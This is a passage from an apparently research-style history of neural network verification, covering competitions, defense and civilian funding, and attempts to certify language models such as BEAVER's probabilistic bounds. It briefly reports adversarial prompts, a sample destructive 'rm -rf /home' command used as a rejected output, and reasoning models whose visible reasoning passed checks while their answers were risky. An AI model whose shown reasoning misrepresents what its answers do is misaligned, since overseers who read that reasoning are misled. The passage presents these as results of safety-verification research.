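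- The object detector has a much smaller core than the original.
- The quadrotor in the stability benchmark follows a small ReLU network trained to imitate its physics, which removes the trigonometric functions.
- The indoor camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimeter.

They also remove instances that are too easy. The α,β-CROWN team dropped every CIFAR-100 image that plain CROWN could verify. The remaining problems are slightly too hard for the simplest methods, but the best methods can solve most of them.

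The people who choose the problems are largely the same people who try to solve them. Of the 23 benchmarks with a description, 13 came from teams that also entered a tool in 2026, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. Six of the nine organizers who wrote the 2026 report also entered tools. This overlap is normal in a small field, and public code and results make favoritism easier to detect. Still, a problem that nobody in this group can make progress on is unlikely to get many votes.

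ARCH-COMP shows that a competition can only steer research so far. The docking benchmark has stayed on its list, and nobody has solved it. The controllers are no larger than in 2019, although the organizers ask for bigger networks and more realistic physics. Publishing a problem apparently does little if existing methods can't begin to solve it.

The cruise control problem is the best evidence from the competitions of Assured Autonomy's influence. Two of the three teams in the 2019 contest, at Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania, worked for the program. Researchers in Germany, Denmark, Mexico and Uruguay now test their tools on the cruise control problem from that contest, and a version of it entered VNN-COMP in 2026. This is a specific link between the program's researchers and outsiders, but a modest one, because Sasaki and colleagues also cite a commercial software example for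 the cruise control system, and someone else could easily have proposed a test in which one car follows another.

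## Who paid for the research and where the researchers went

The cruise control problem is one way Assured Autonomy reached outside researchers. Defense agencies could also have shaped the field more directly, by paying the people who developed its main methods. Researchers usually name their funders at the end of a paper, so readers can check how often defense agencies are among them.

A funding acknowledgment doesn't show how the money affected the research, and it usually doesn't give the amount. Sometimes the money supported only one of several authors. This comparison covers a selection of well-known works, so its counts don't describe the whole field.

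### One problem, several funders

The best evidence of what a funder changed comes from teams that worked on the same problem with different funders. In late 2017, such teams were working on provable defenses, which train an image classifier so that a fast verifier can prove its local robustness afterward.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) proposed one such method in *Certified defenses against adversarial examples*. They thank the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, two organizations that fund work on the risks of advanced AI. Steinhardt also had fellowships from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Hertz Foundation. Wong and Kolter (2017) proposed another method in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. They name only DARPA as a funder, which supported them through a Young Faculty Award. Raghunathan and colleagues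 describe the two projects as parallel and independent, and say Wong and Kolter's work appeared shortly after the first version of their own.

Both teams worked with images of handwritten digits and assumed that an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no such attack could raise their network's error rate above 35%. Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same design and proved a limit of 26%. Their method also worked on deeper networks, and with four layers the limit fell to 5.8%. DARPA had paid for this method, which scaled better, but the philanthropies had paid for the one that came out first. Without DARPA's award, researchers would therefore still have started training networks for provability at about the same time, though perhaps with weaker results at first.

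Any delay might have been short. In March 2018, a team at DeepMind published *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, which uses related mathematics to bound the error of networks not trained for provability. The team names no outside funder. It knew of both earlier papers, so its work is weaker evidence of a short delay than a fully independent discovery would be.

DARPA's award to Wong and Kolter was also separate from Assured Autonomy. Their paper appeared in November 2017, six months before that program's research was due to begin.

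### Funders of work on single networks

The history of the two best-known families of verifiers suggests that defense agencies often funded research after it had succeeded. Katz and colleagues name Intel as Reluplex's funder and mention no defense agency. In *Marabou*, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists eleven sources of support for Marabou, Reluplex's successor. They include a DARPA contract whose number dates it to 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration, the NSF, the Israel Science Foundation and several companies.

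CROWN has a similar funding history. In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues thank the NSF, several technology companies and two MIT partnerships. Three years later, *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which describes the method behind α,β-CROWN, lists the Army Research Laboratory and AFRL alongside civilian funders. In both families, the work that introduced the first method credits no defense agency, and military support appeared after the approach had shown promise.

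The sample also includes randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used 100,000 copies per image to calculate how large a change the classifier could withstand. The guarantee is statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance of overstating that size. The method made it possible to certify an ImageNet classifier, at 110 seconds per image. The only funding they name is a grant to Cohen from the Bosch Center for AI.

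| Work | Defense funders named | Other funders named |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | none | Intel |
| Wong and Kolter | DARPA | none |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | none | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Hertz Foundation, NSF |
| DeepMind's dual approach | none | none; the authors worked at DeepMind |
| CROWN | none | NSF, Intel, Google, NVIDIA, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, MIT-Skoltech program |
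| Randomized smoothing | none | Bosch |
| Marabou | DARPA | Federal Aviation Administration, NSF, Israel Science Foundation, Binational Science Foundation, Semiconductor Research Corporation, Intel, Ford, Siemens, General Electric, a Stanford student program |
| β-CROWN | Army Research Laboratory, AFRL | NSF, Google, Bosch, Capital One, J.P. Morgan |

Three of these eight works list a defense funder, four list the NSF, and six had support from companies, counting DeepMind. Only Marabou lists a civil aviation funder, and only one work lists philanthropies concerned with AI risk. None lists a European public funder, although two of the companies, Bosch and Siemens, are German. This distribution suggests that many funders, mostly companies and the NSF, supported similar work, and it doesn't fit a history in which defense agencies created the verification of single networks.

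The labels in the table can also mislead, because DARPA may have funded a paper that acknowledges only AFRL. The contract number for Marabou's DARPA money starts with FA8750, as does the one *Beta-CROWN* gives for its AFRL money, so the Air Force evidently handles some of DARPA's contracts.

Defense money didn't always lead to work on vehicles, either. *Beta-CROWN* demonstrates its method only on image classifiers and leaves reinforcement learning to future work. Part of its military funding came from a Young Investigator award, and Wong and Kolter's DARPA money also came from an award for early-career researchers. Such awards typically give researchers more freedom than a contract for a particular vehicle.

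*Beta-CROWN* compares β-CROWN with BaDNB, which another team was developing at the same time, so we can estimate how much verification would have lost without β-CROWN. On three sets of image problems, BaDNB took on average between 1.8 and 2.6 times as long. With only BaDNB, verification would have been slower but still possible. CROWN also had a close equivalent in DeepPoly, which researchers at ETH Zurich developed. *Beta-CROWN* treats CROWN and DeepPoly as a single method in its comparisons.

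### Funders of closed-loop tools

All four closed-loop tools have a link to defense funding, compared with three of the eight works on single networks. Assured Autonomy paid for Verisig, and AFRL paid for part of Sherlock. NNV came from Vanderbilt and VerifAI from Berkeley, and both universities were on Assured Autonomy teams.

A plausible reason for the difference is that technology companies had their own interest in image classifiers, and a graduate student could study one with public data and a graphics processor. Closed-loop verification requires a model of a machine and someone who cares whether that machine is safe, and the Pentagon was willing to pay for both in 2018.

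But the four tools don't represent all closed-loop research. CORA, the reachability tool from Munich, gave its developers a general method for analyzing moving machines before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, since Ladner and colleagues cite a 2015 introduction to it. CORA's developers later extended it to neural networks. Without DARPA's program, European researchers would probably have taken up the same problem, though perhaps a few years later.

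Vanderbilt University's project for DARPA also went beyond controllers. The university describes a goal of verifying networks such as VGG-16, a large image classifier, in less than 60 minutes. VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark based on VGG-16. The project may have influenced that choice, but VGG-16 was already a standard network, and many researchers would have picked it as a difficult test.

### Who supports the competitions

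SafeIntelligence, which sells verification software, and MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, paid for the computing at the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP. Both have an interest in the subject, and two of the competing tools, CORA and NNV, need a MATLAB license. For the research itself, Ladner and colleagues acknowledge support from AFRL, AFOSR, the NSF, DARPA's ANSR program and the German Research Foundation.

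The public grants probably provided much more money. The time limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours, so running all 13 tools on all 30 benchmarks would take no more than 2,340 machine-hours. At a few dollars an hour, that is less than $10,000, a small fraction of what it costs to employ researchers. Test runs also cost money, and the organizers consider the cost high enough that they published their evaluation software so teams could test tools on their own servers.

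The acknowledgments don't match grants to people or tasks. They include a summer fellowship program that places professors at an Air Force laboratory and AFOSR research awards from 2019 to 2022. A professor with such an award may have spent part of the award period organizing the competition, but the Air Force didn't necessarily ask for one. The only DARPA program listed is ANSR. Assured Autonomy, which was due to end in April 2022, does not appear.

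By 2026, the competition also no longer depended on American teams. Six of the 13 tools came from American universities, six from institutions in Australia, Britain, France, Germany and India, and one from a developer with no affiliation. Some of the foreign teams may have had American grants, but the acknowledgments also include a German grant, so other governments pay for this work too.

### DARPA's tools portal

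DARPA wanted the tools from its Assured Autonomy program to be public, and the program set up a website for them, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. The site advertises tools for "commercial and defense sectors" and, like the program, emphasizes military vehicles. At least one sentence on the site apparently came from a program document, because it still contains a stray footnote number.

The portal has a searchable list of tools and a list of publications, which includes the 2019 ARCH-COMP report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. That listing is further evidence of a link between the program and the first closed-loop competition. The competition was part of an existing workshop, where CORA's developers had presented their tool in 2015. The program's researchers added a category to a meeting that already had an audience, which probably helped outsiders find the problems.

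The portal seems less important as a way of distributing software. Its page on Marabou describes a tool that reads .nnet and TensorFlow files and handles two kinds of network. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes Marabou as also supporting graph neural networks, and directs readers to the code-sharing site GitHub. Marabou's developers kept working on it while its portal page went out of date. A listing on the portal shows that DARPA wanted to share a tool, but not that anyone obtained the tool from DARPA or that the agency paid for most of it.

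### Five careers

Sandeep Neema's career shows how closely DARPA and its contractors can be connected. According to DARPA's biography, Neema earned a doctorate at Vanderbilt before creating Assured Autonomy and ANSR. The biography lists cyber-physical systems and model-based design among Neema's research interests. Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain fits both interests, and work on it began before Neema became a professor there.

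None of this shows that DARPA favored Vanderbilt, which had long experience in the area. But it is hard to tell whether Vanderbilt worked on assurance toolchains because DARPA asked for them, or DARPA asked for them because people from Vanderbilt thought they were needed.

Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak are a clearer link between defense-funded research and the wider field. Johnson was a co-investigator on the Vanderbilt project. Bak, now at Stony Brook University, wrote the paper on faster star sets with Johnson and an AFRL researcher. Both co-wrote the VNN-COMP reports for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the review of the competition's first three years. They therefore had a say in the rules, file formats and scoring that teams around the world now use.

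But they shared that work with people who had different funding. The 2026 report has nine authors from four countries, and its two lead authors are at German universities. Another organizer, Haoze Wu, was on Marabou's 2024 team at Stanford and has since moved to Amherst College and VMware Research. DARPA shares credit for supporting Marabou with ten other funders.

Sanjit Seshia developed his main ideas, including the advice to specify the whole system, before the Assured Autonomy program began. The program gave the Berkeley group Boeing's taxiing system to try that advice on. Seshia was still working with Fremont on Scenic-based verification in 2025, three years after the program was due to end. The money seems to have paid for a realistic test of an existing research agenda, which continued without it.

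Zico Kolter moved furthest from the original subject. After the DARPA-funded work on provable defenses, he helped develop randomized smoothing and β-CROWN, and he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. His appointment is a direct personal link between verification research and a company that makes language models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI uses verification, since the company could have appointed him for his general expertise in security and robustness.

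These five people are all prominent, so their careers can't show what usually happened to researchers in the program. A fairer test would follow every student Assured Autonomy supported and compare them with similar students who had other funding.

### The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

In 2023 the NSF opened a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Its name uses "learning-enabled", a term DARPA had popularized. Neema's briefing had made "learning-enabled components" the subject of Assured Autonomy six years earlier. Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the new program, had earlier supported Raghunathan and colleagues' work on certified defenses.

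The program is good evidence that the vocabulary spread to a civilian agency and to funders concerned with AI risk, but weaker evidence that DARPA's methods spread too. A funder can use the same term for systems that learn without adopting the proofs, monitors and assurance cases that DARPA combined with it.

Even verification researchers did not all adopt the term. The abstract of the 2019 ARCH-COMP report, which the portal lists, uses "neural network control systems" instead. Ladner and colleagues begin their 2026 report with "deep-learning-based systems".

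The NSF program also has no clear link to VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues list five NSF grants by number but don't name the programs that awarded them. NSF grant numbers begin with the fiscal year of the proposal, and these begin with 21 or 22, so the grants probably came from earlier programs.

### What probably depended on defense money

The vehicle demonstrations depended most clearly on the program. Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the Army supplied vehicles, simulators and engineers because the program was organized around these demonstrations. A university team with an ordinary research grant would have had trouble getting time on a test aircraft, and a company testing its own vehicle would have had little reason to share the problem with competitors. The public version of the taxiing problem, which researchers later studied with NASA and NSF money, probably depended on the program too.

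Defense agencies also supported all three entrants in the first closed-loop competition, held in 2019. Without that support, Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania and Colorado might still have built such tools, but probably not all in time to compete. This funding probably mainly affected the timing of the work and the choice of problems, because the underlying reachability methods were older and researchers elsewhere were able to extend them.

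Most of the work on single networks would probably have happened without military support. Reluplex and the two main test problems came from outside Assured Autonomy, CROWN had a close equivalent in Zurich, and more than one team developed provable defenses at the same time. Military support may have made Marabou and β-CROWN better or faster, but each also had civilian funders who could have kept at least part of the work going.

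VNN-COMP is harder to classify. Two of its longest-serving organizers came out of research with Air Force and DARPA ties, and an early contest needs a few people with time to write rules and run other people's software. By 2020, though, there were enough competing verifiers that somebody had good reason to compare them. Defense grants may well have determined who organized the competition and when it started, but without them the field would probably have set up a common test before long.

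## Attempts to verify language models

Assured Autonomy did not cover language models. Since at least 2019, however, researchers have tried to prove properties of networks that process text, first small classifiers and more recently models with up to 70 billion parameters. They have obtained some guarantees, but each covers a tiny share of what people might type.

### Too many prompts to check

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, ten-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only query the model has to try all of them in the worst case.

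An image classifier has even more possible inputs, but each pixel is a number, so a verifier can check a whole range of brightness values at once. The words "safe" and "unsafe" have no such range between them. However, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GPT-2 small, an open model with 124 million parameters, uses 768 numbers per token. Many verification attempts use a small region around these embeddings as the input set.

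### Why attention loosens the bounds

Most language models are transformers, and their distinctive operation is attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query q with the key kⱼ of every token so far, then takes a weighted average of the values vⱼ:

scoreⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d,

weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens),

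output = sum of weightⱼ × vⱼ.

Here d is the length of a key, and the step from scores to weights is the softmax.

A ReLU neuron takes a single number as input, so a verifier can enclose its graph between two straight lines. The softmax turns one score per token into weights, and raising any score lowers all the other weights. For example, if two tokens have values 1 and 3 and each score lies between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A verifier that bounds the weights separately computes an output range from 0.27 × 1 + 0.27 × 3 = 1.08 to 0.73 × 1 + 0.73 × 3 = 2.92. But the weights must add up to 1, so the true range is 1.54 to 2.46.

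Attention scores are also hard to bound because each one multiplies two uncertain quantities. If a query and a key both equal x, with x between −1 and 1, their product is x², which is never negative. A verifier that tracks only their separate ranges must still allow for a product as low as −1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, as in other deep networks.

### From synonyms to small transformers

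In 2019, Jia and others published a way to certify that replacing words with synonyms won't change a text classifier's prediction. For each word, the verifier finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its acceptable synonyms. It then computes limits on the classifier's output for the whole set of boxes. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) still uses such boxes and allows up to eight synonyms per word, so one calculation can cover as many as 9²⁰ (about 10¹⁹) variants of a 20-word sentence.

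However, a box also contains points that belong to none of the synonyms. If two synonyms have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), their box includes (1, 0), which might be close to a word with another meaning. The proof has to cover that point too, so it may fail even when every real substitution is harmless.

In 2020, a team including Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, two of CROWN's developers, extended bound propagation to transformers. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov et al., 2021) used zonotopes, which are sets of the form c + Gα where every entry of α lies between −1 and 1. As in a star set, several quantities can depend on the same α, so the verifier keeps some of the relations between them.

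Both methods mainly covered changes to the embeddings. Such changes can represent replacing a word but not inserting or deleting one. An extra word at the start of a sentence shifts every later word by one position, so a verifier that compares the two sentences position by position computes a very large distance between them. Work on verifying small transformers has continued, for example in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* by Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026).

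### Boxes around sentences in safeNLP

In the VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP, the network to be verified is a small classifier without attention, with 128 hidden ReLU units and about 4,000 parameters. A separate program first turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates, which the classifier takes as input. Each specification describes a box around such points, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. This is mathematically very close to verifying local robustness for a photograph, with 30 numbers instead of thousands of pixels. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general methodology for certifying the robustness of language classifiers.

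Suppose a classifier has to recognize when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. A verifier might prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in a box around the encoding of "Are you a robot?" That proof applies to "Am I speaking to a real person?" only if the program that encodes sentences places the second question inside the box, and the proof doesn't cover that program.

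With 30 coordinates, a new paraphrase can easily fall outside the box. If it has a 99% chance of lying within the box's range for each coordinate, independently of the others, it has only a 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% chance of lying inside the box. A larger box would contain more paraphrases but also more sentences with other meanings, and at some size the property becomes false.

Counterexamples are just as hard to interpret. Most safeNLP instances have one, but it is only a list of 30 numbers that the classifier gets wrong, and there may be no sentence that produces those numbers.

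### Tighter bounds on attention

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves the softmax problem exactly when each score has a known range. The output is smallest when the tokens with the smallest values have scores at the top of their ranges and the rest have scores at the bottom. The only unknown is how many tokens get high scores, so with K tokens there are K + 1 cases to compare instead of all 2ᴷ combinations of high and low scores. In the two-token example, the output is 2 if both scores are low, 2 if both are high, and 1.54 if only the token with value 1 has a high score, so the minimum is 1.54.

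Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on small image models with one layer of attention, where each token is an image patch. For a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the share of images they could certify rose from 20% to 78%. On artificially generated attention problems, however, the share they could certify fell from 18% with 4 tokens to less than 1% with 16, and to zero with 32, which is fewer tokens than many everyday prompts contain.

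The main difficulty may be the multiplication of queries and keys rather than the softmax. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that this multiplication makes the exact problem hard. If the query can vary, finding the worst case over boxes is NP-hard even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, or if each token has a list of allowed substitutions, a computer can find the exact worst case efficiently. *Vertex-Softmax* fits this explanation because its calculation is fast once it has the score ranges, and much of the remaining error comes from those ranges.

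Ataei bounds the products with conic programming, an extension of linear programming that allows certain curved constraints. Halving the allowed change to the input reduces the error of this bound to about a quarter, but only halves the true range of the output. The bound therefore becomes relatively more accurate for small changes, whereas plain intervals overestimate the range by a fixed fraction however small the change.

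GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention units called heads. Ataei's bound was tighter than CROWN's on all 144 heads, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. It limits how far a chosen quantity in a single head's output can move, but does not determine which word the whole model will produce. Huang, Wei and colleagues also work on the products, proposing adjustable linear bounds for them in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

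### Certificates for all of GPT-2

At least one paper, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), attempts to verify a whole language model. It covers all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and its full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method is meant to certify that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing a prompt change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

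These certificates are not strictly sound and are closer to careful testing than to proof, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, tests on the same 50 samples at three sizes of change found no errors, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of almost 6% at 95% confidence.

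*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the reachability tool CORA on GPT-2 and other open models, analyzing them one block of layers at a time. Both works belong to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what a network does from its internal parts. A verifier can test whether an explanation that fits one input also holds for all nearby inputs.

### Text of any length

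Verifying a transformer takes more computation as the text gets longer. Xie and Alanwar study a different type of language model, the state-space model, which reads one token at a time and summarizes what it has read in a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, each number h in the state changes according to

h′ = ah + u,

where u comes from the new token and a determines how much of the old state remains. Suppose a = 0.9 and u always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If h starts at zero, it can never exceed 1, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. This short argument covers a text of any length. In Mamba, a well-known model of this type, a and u depend on the text, so the verifier has to compute ranges for them first.

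The method resembles closed-loop analysis of a vehicle and can also fail because of the wrapping effect, which occurs in some state-space models because they rotate their state at every step. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step shrinks the existing state by 15%, but the box around it grows by 20%.

Xie and Alanwar trained small models so that certificates would hold no matter how many times a passage was repeated before the document, even if each copy was slightly altered. On one task, a simple type of recurrent model kept most of its certificates and classified more than 80% of unaltered documents correctly. Mamba models trained the same way classified fewer than 78% correctly in two of three training runs. Certificates for any text made from a given set of tokens were informative mainly when the set contained a single token.

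### From a Markov chain to BEAVER

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so one can ask how likely a bad response to a given prompt is. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain, in which each state is the text so far and each step adds a token with the probability the model assigns to it. PCTL is a logic for statements about probability and time, such as "with probability at most 1%, an insult appears within the next 20 tokens". A probabilistic model checker, the kind of program Păsăreanu and colleagues used for the taxiing aircraft, can check such statements.

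The full chain is much too large to analyze, since five steps with 50,000 possible tokens at each step give about 3 × 10²³ paths. The analysis must therefore follow only some of the tokens for a limited number of steps. A result about this smaller chain applies to the real model only if the analysis also accounts for the probability of the paths it leaves out.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do account for it. Their verifier needs a prompt and a checker, a program that decides whether a complete response is acceptable. It computes limits on the probability that the model gives an acceptable response, using a growing tree of partial responses. At each step, it takes the most probable response that is still unresolved. If that response is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens and adds them to the tree. If the response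 is complete, BEAVER runs the checker. At any point,

lower bound = total probability of the responses found acceptable,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses found unacceptable.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to write a command to list all files in a directory. The checker rejects any response containing `rm`, which deletes files, `chmod`, which changes permissions, or the name of the system's password file. The first run of the model gives `ls` a probability of 0.60 as the first token, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12 and `chmod` 0.05. BEAVER then resolves everything with a probability above 0.08:

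| Complete response | Probability | Verdict | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | acceptable | 0.30 | 1 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | acceptable | 0.48 | 1 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | acceptable | 0.58 | 1 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | unacceptable | 0.58 | 0.91 |

After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has bounded the probability of an acceptable response between 0.58 and 0.91. Nothing written after `rm` or `chmod` can make the response acceptable, so BEAVER could reject both immediately. This would lower the upper bound to 1 − 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.83 and save three runs.

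BEAVER's search is a form of branch and bound. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that it reaches a given tolerance in the fewest runs possible for a search that extends one partial response per run. A longer response is never more probable than its own beginning, so any such search must extend every partial response whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

### What BEAVER found

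Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, which included instructions meant to provoke bad behavior:

- In the privacy task, the model saw five people's names and email addresses and then another name. It failed if it produced a real address from the benchmark's list, which comes from the emails of the company Enron.
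- In the code task, it had to continue a C or C++ program without matching a list of insecure patterns.
- In the toxicity task, it had to continue a provocative text without triggering Detoxify, a trained classifier.

The researchers called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response was provably below 90%, and safe if it was provably at least 90%. They compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws responses at random and uses the probability of each new one to update the same two bounds. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, and the sampler needed 4.4 times as many runs of the model. On code, BEAVER certified only 1.2 times as many as risky. On privacy, the two methods classified the prompts similarly, but the sampler needed 13 times as many runs.

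The factor of 7.6 applies only when the result of sampling must be certain. The limit of 2,500 runs per prompt allows 78 responses of the maximum length, 32 tokens. If half of those were toxic, an ordinary statistical test would leave almost no doubt that more than 10% of the model's responses to that prompt are toxic. BEAVER removes the remaining doubt and gives the same result every time, which matters if someone else has to confirm it.

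BEAVER also left 46% of the code results and 21% of the toxicity results undecided across the five models, classifying them as neither safe nor risky. On toxicity, the average gap between the two bounds ranged from 22% to 39% across models, although the search was meant to resolve everything with a probability above 0.1%. The gap is the combined probability of a very large number of unlikely responses. Proving that a bad response has a probability below one in a million would require resolving nearly all of them, and there are far more of them for long answers than for 32-token ones.

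A prompt judged "safe" may still produce an unacceptable response almost one time in ten. The verdict also depends on the checker. Detoxify is a neural network that nobody has verified, and a rule for detecting insecure code may miss an insecure program. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so a guarantee can only apply relative to the chosen checker.

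Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER on two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. People often judge such a model by reading its reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task, then computed bounds for the answers that could follow. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Ten prompts are too few to estimate how common this is, but the individual findings are certain for the checker they used.

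### Replacing the model with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues want to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyze. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and assigns a weight to each transition between them. It computes the weight of a text by multiplying the weights along each path for that text and adding up the products. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

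Agarwal and colleagues translate a one-layer transformer into an automaton in two steps. First, they rewrite the transformer as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time. This is possible because attention is a weighted average, which a program can compute by keeping a running total as it reads. Their formulas divide by the total twice, but leaving out the last division corrects this. Second, they record the recurrent network's output for many texts in a table and use a matrix approximation to extract an automaton.

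Both steps become much harder for a real language model. The running total depends on the query of the last token, which the network has not yet read. In a one-layer model without position information, the query depends only on which token comes last, so a network could keep a separate total for each of the 50,000 possible tokens. In a deeper model, the query depends on the entire preceding text. The table has a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length, so even a limit of two tokens gives about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

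Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to an automaton's, using only samples from the model. If the two are close, conclusions about the automaton apply approximately to the model. Close distributions can still differ on rare responses, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

### Where the methods came from

Much of the work on changes to embeddings grew out of the verification of image classifiers. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi build on auto_LiRPA, the same library that α,β-CROWN uses, and safeNLP runs on the same tools as ACAS Xu. Several researchers who built earlier verifiers have also worked on language models. Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is one of Casadio's co-authors, and Clark Barrett, Omri Isac and Haoze Wu of the Marabou team worked with Huang. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who develop the competition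 verifier NeuralSAT, co-wrote a 2026 paper on a tool called ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues cite.

The verification of moving machines contributed less, but it did have some influence. CORA began as a tool for such machines, and Xie and Alanwar rely on the theory of the wrapping effect. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to the original problem, because its language model chooses actions one at a time, as a controller does.

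BEAVER has a looser connection to this tradition. One of its developers, Gagandeep Singh, had worked on DeepPoly, and branch and bound is a standard technique in neural network verification. But BEAVER runs the model normally and adds up probabilities instead of passing a set of inputs through the layers, so it can handle models with 70 billion parameters without bounding the softmax. Bounded model checking comes from the older study of probabilistic systems, weighted automata come from formal language theory, and Ataei's certificates come from mathematical optimization.

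The most direct link between Assured Autonomy and this work is a citation in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. The cited paper, which Neema co-wrote, is about using formal methods to reduce false statements by language models. It shows that the program's founder was interested in the subject, but not that this work adopted the program's methods.

### What the guarantees cover

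| Work | Model | Property | Inputs covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonaert and colleagues | small transformers | label stays the same | region around one text's embeddings | proof |
| safeNLP | classifier with 4,000 parameters | label is right | box in 30 dimensions | proof |
| Xie and Alanwar | small state-space and recurrent models | label stays the same | altered, repeated passages of any length | proof |
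| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | one-layer image models | label stays the same | small changes to one image | proof |
| Ataei | GPT-2 small, one head at a time | limit on a quantity in the head's output | region around the head's inputs | proof |
| *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* | GPT-2 and others, block by block | output avoids a given set | region around a block's inputs | proof |
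| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | next token stays the same | region around one prompt | relies on a tuned safety factor |
| *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* | open language models | statement about probability and time | one starting text | result for a bounded model |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 4 to 70 billion parameters | checker accepts the response | one prompt | certain limits on a probability |
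| Agarwal and colleagues | one-layer transformer | outputs resemble an automaton's | texts up to a chosen length | approximation and statistical test |

The methods that cover many inputs at once work on small models or parts of larger ones, while the method that works on the largest models covers one prompt at a time. None of these methods supports a general claim such as "this model never reveals private addresses". Verifying that claim would require covering every prompt and responses of any length, and defining "private address" in a way that also applies to addresses that aren't on a fixed list.

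Wadhwa and colleagues come closest to a general statement because they drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for each of the five models. This is good evidence that the models behave badly, and even one risky prompt disproves the claim that a model never reveals an address. It is harder to show that a model behaves well this way, because an attacker can choose a prompt that isn't in the collection. BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt, so checking every possible ten-token prompt one after another would take about 4 × 10⁴¹ years.

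Agarwal and colleagues suggest limiting the inputs to a set with a compact description, such as all texts that match a given pattern. This could suit a model that accepts only a few kinds of command, but people who talk to a chatbot do not follow a pattern.

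## What alignment researchers adopted, rejected or built separately

Alignment researchers discussed formal verification before anyone tried it on a language model, and some did so before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy. Their agendas and essays show who was reading whom but are weaker evidence of influence, because citing a method takes much less effort than using it.

### Early contact, 2015 to 2018

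In 2015, more than 8,000 people signed an open letter on the future of AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research it called for in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Two years before Assured Autonomy began, they cited DARPA's HACMS program as a sign that software verification had advanced, and another DARPA program, SAFE, for its work on computers that resist attack.

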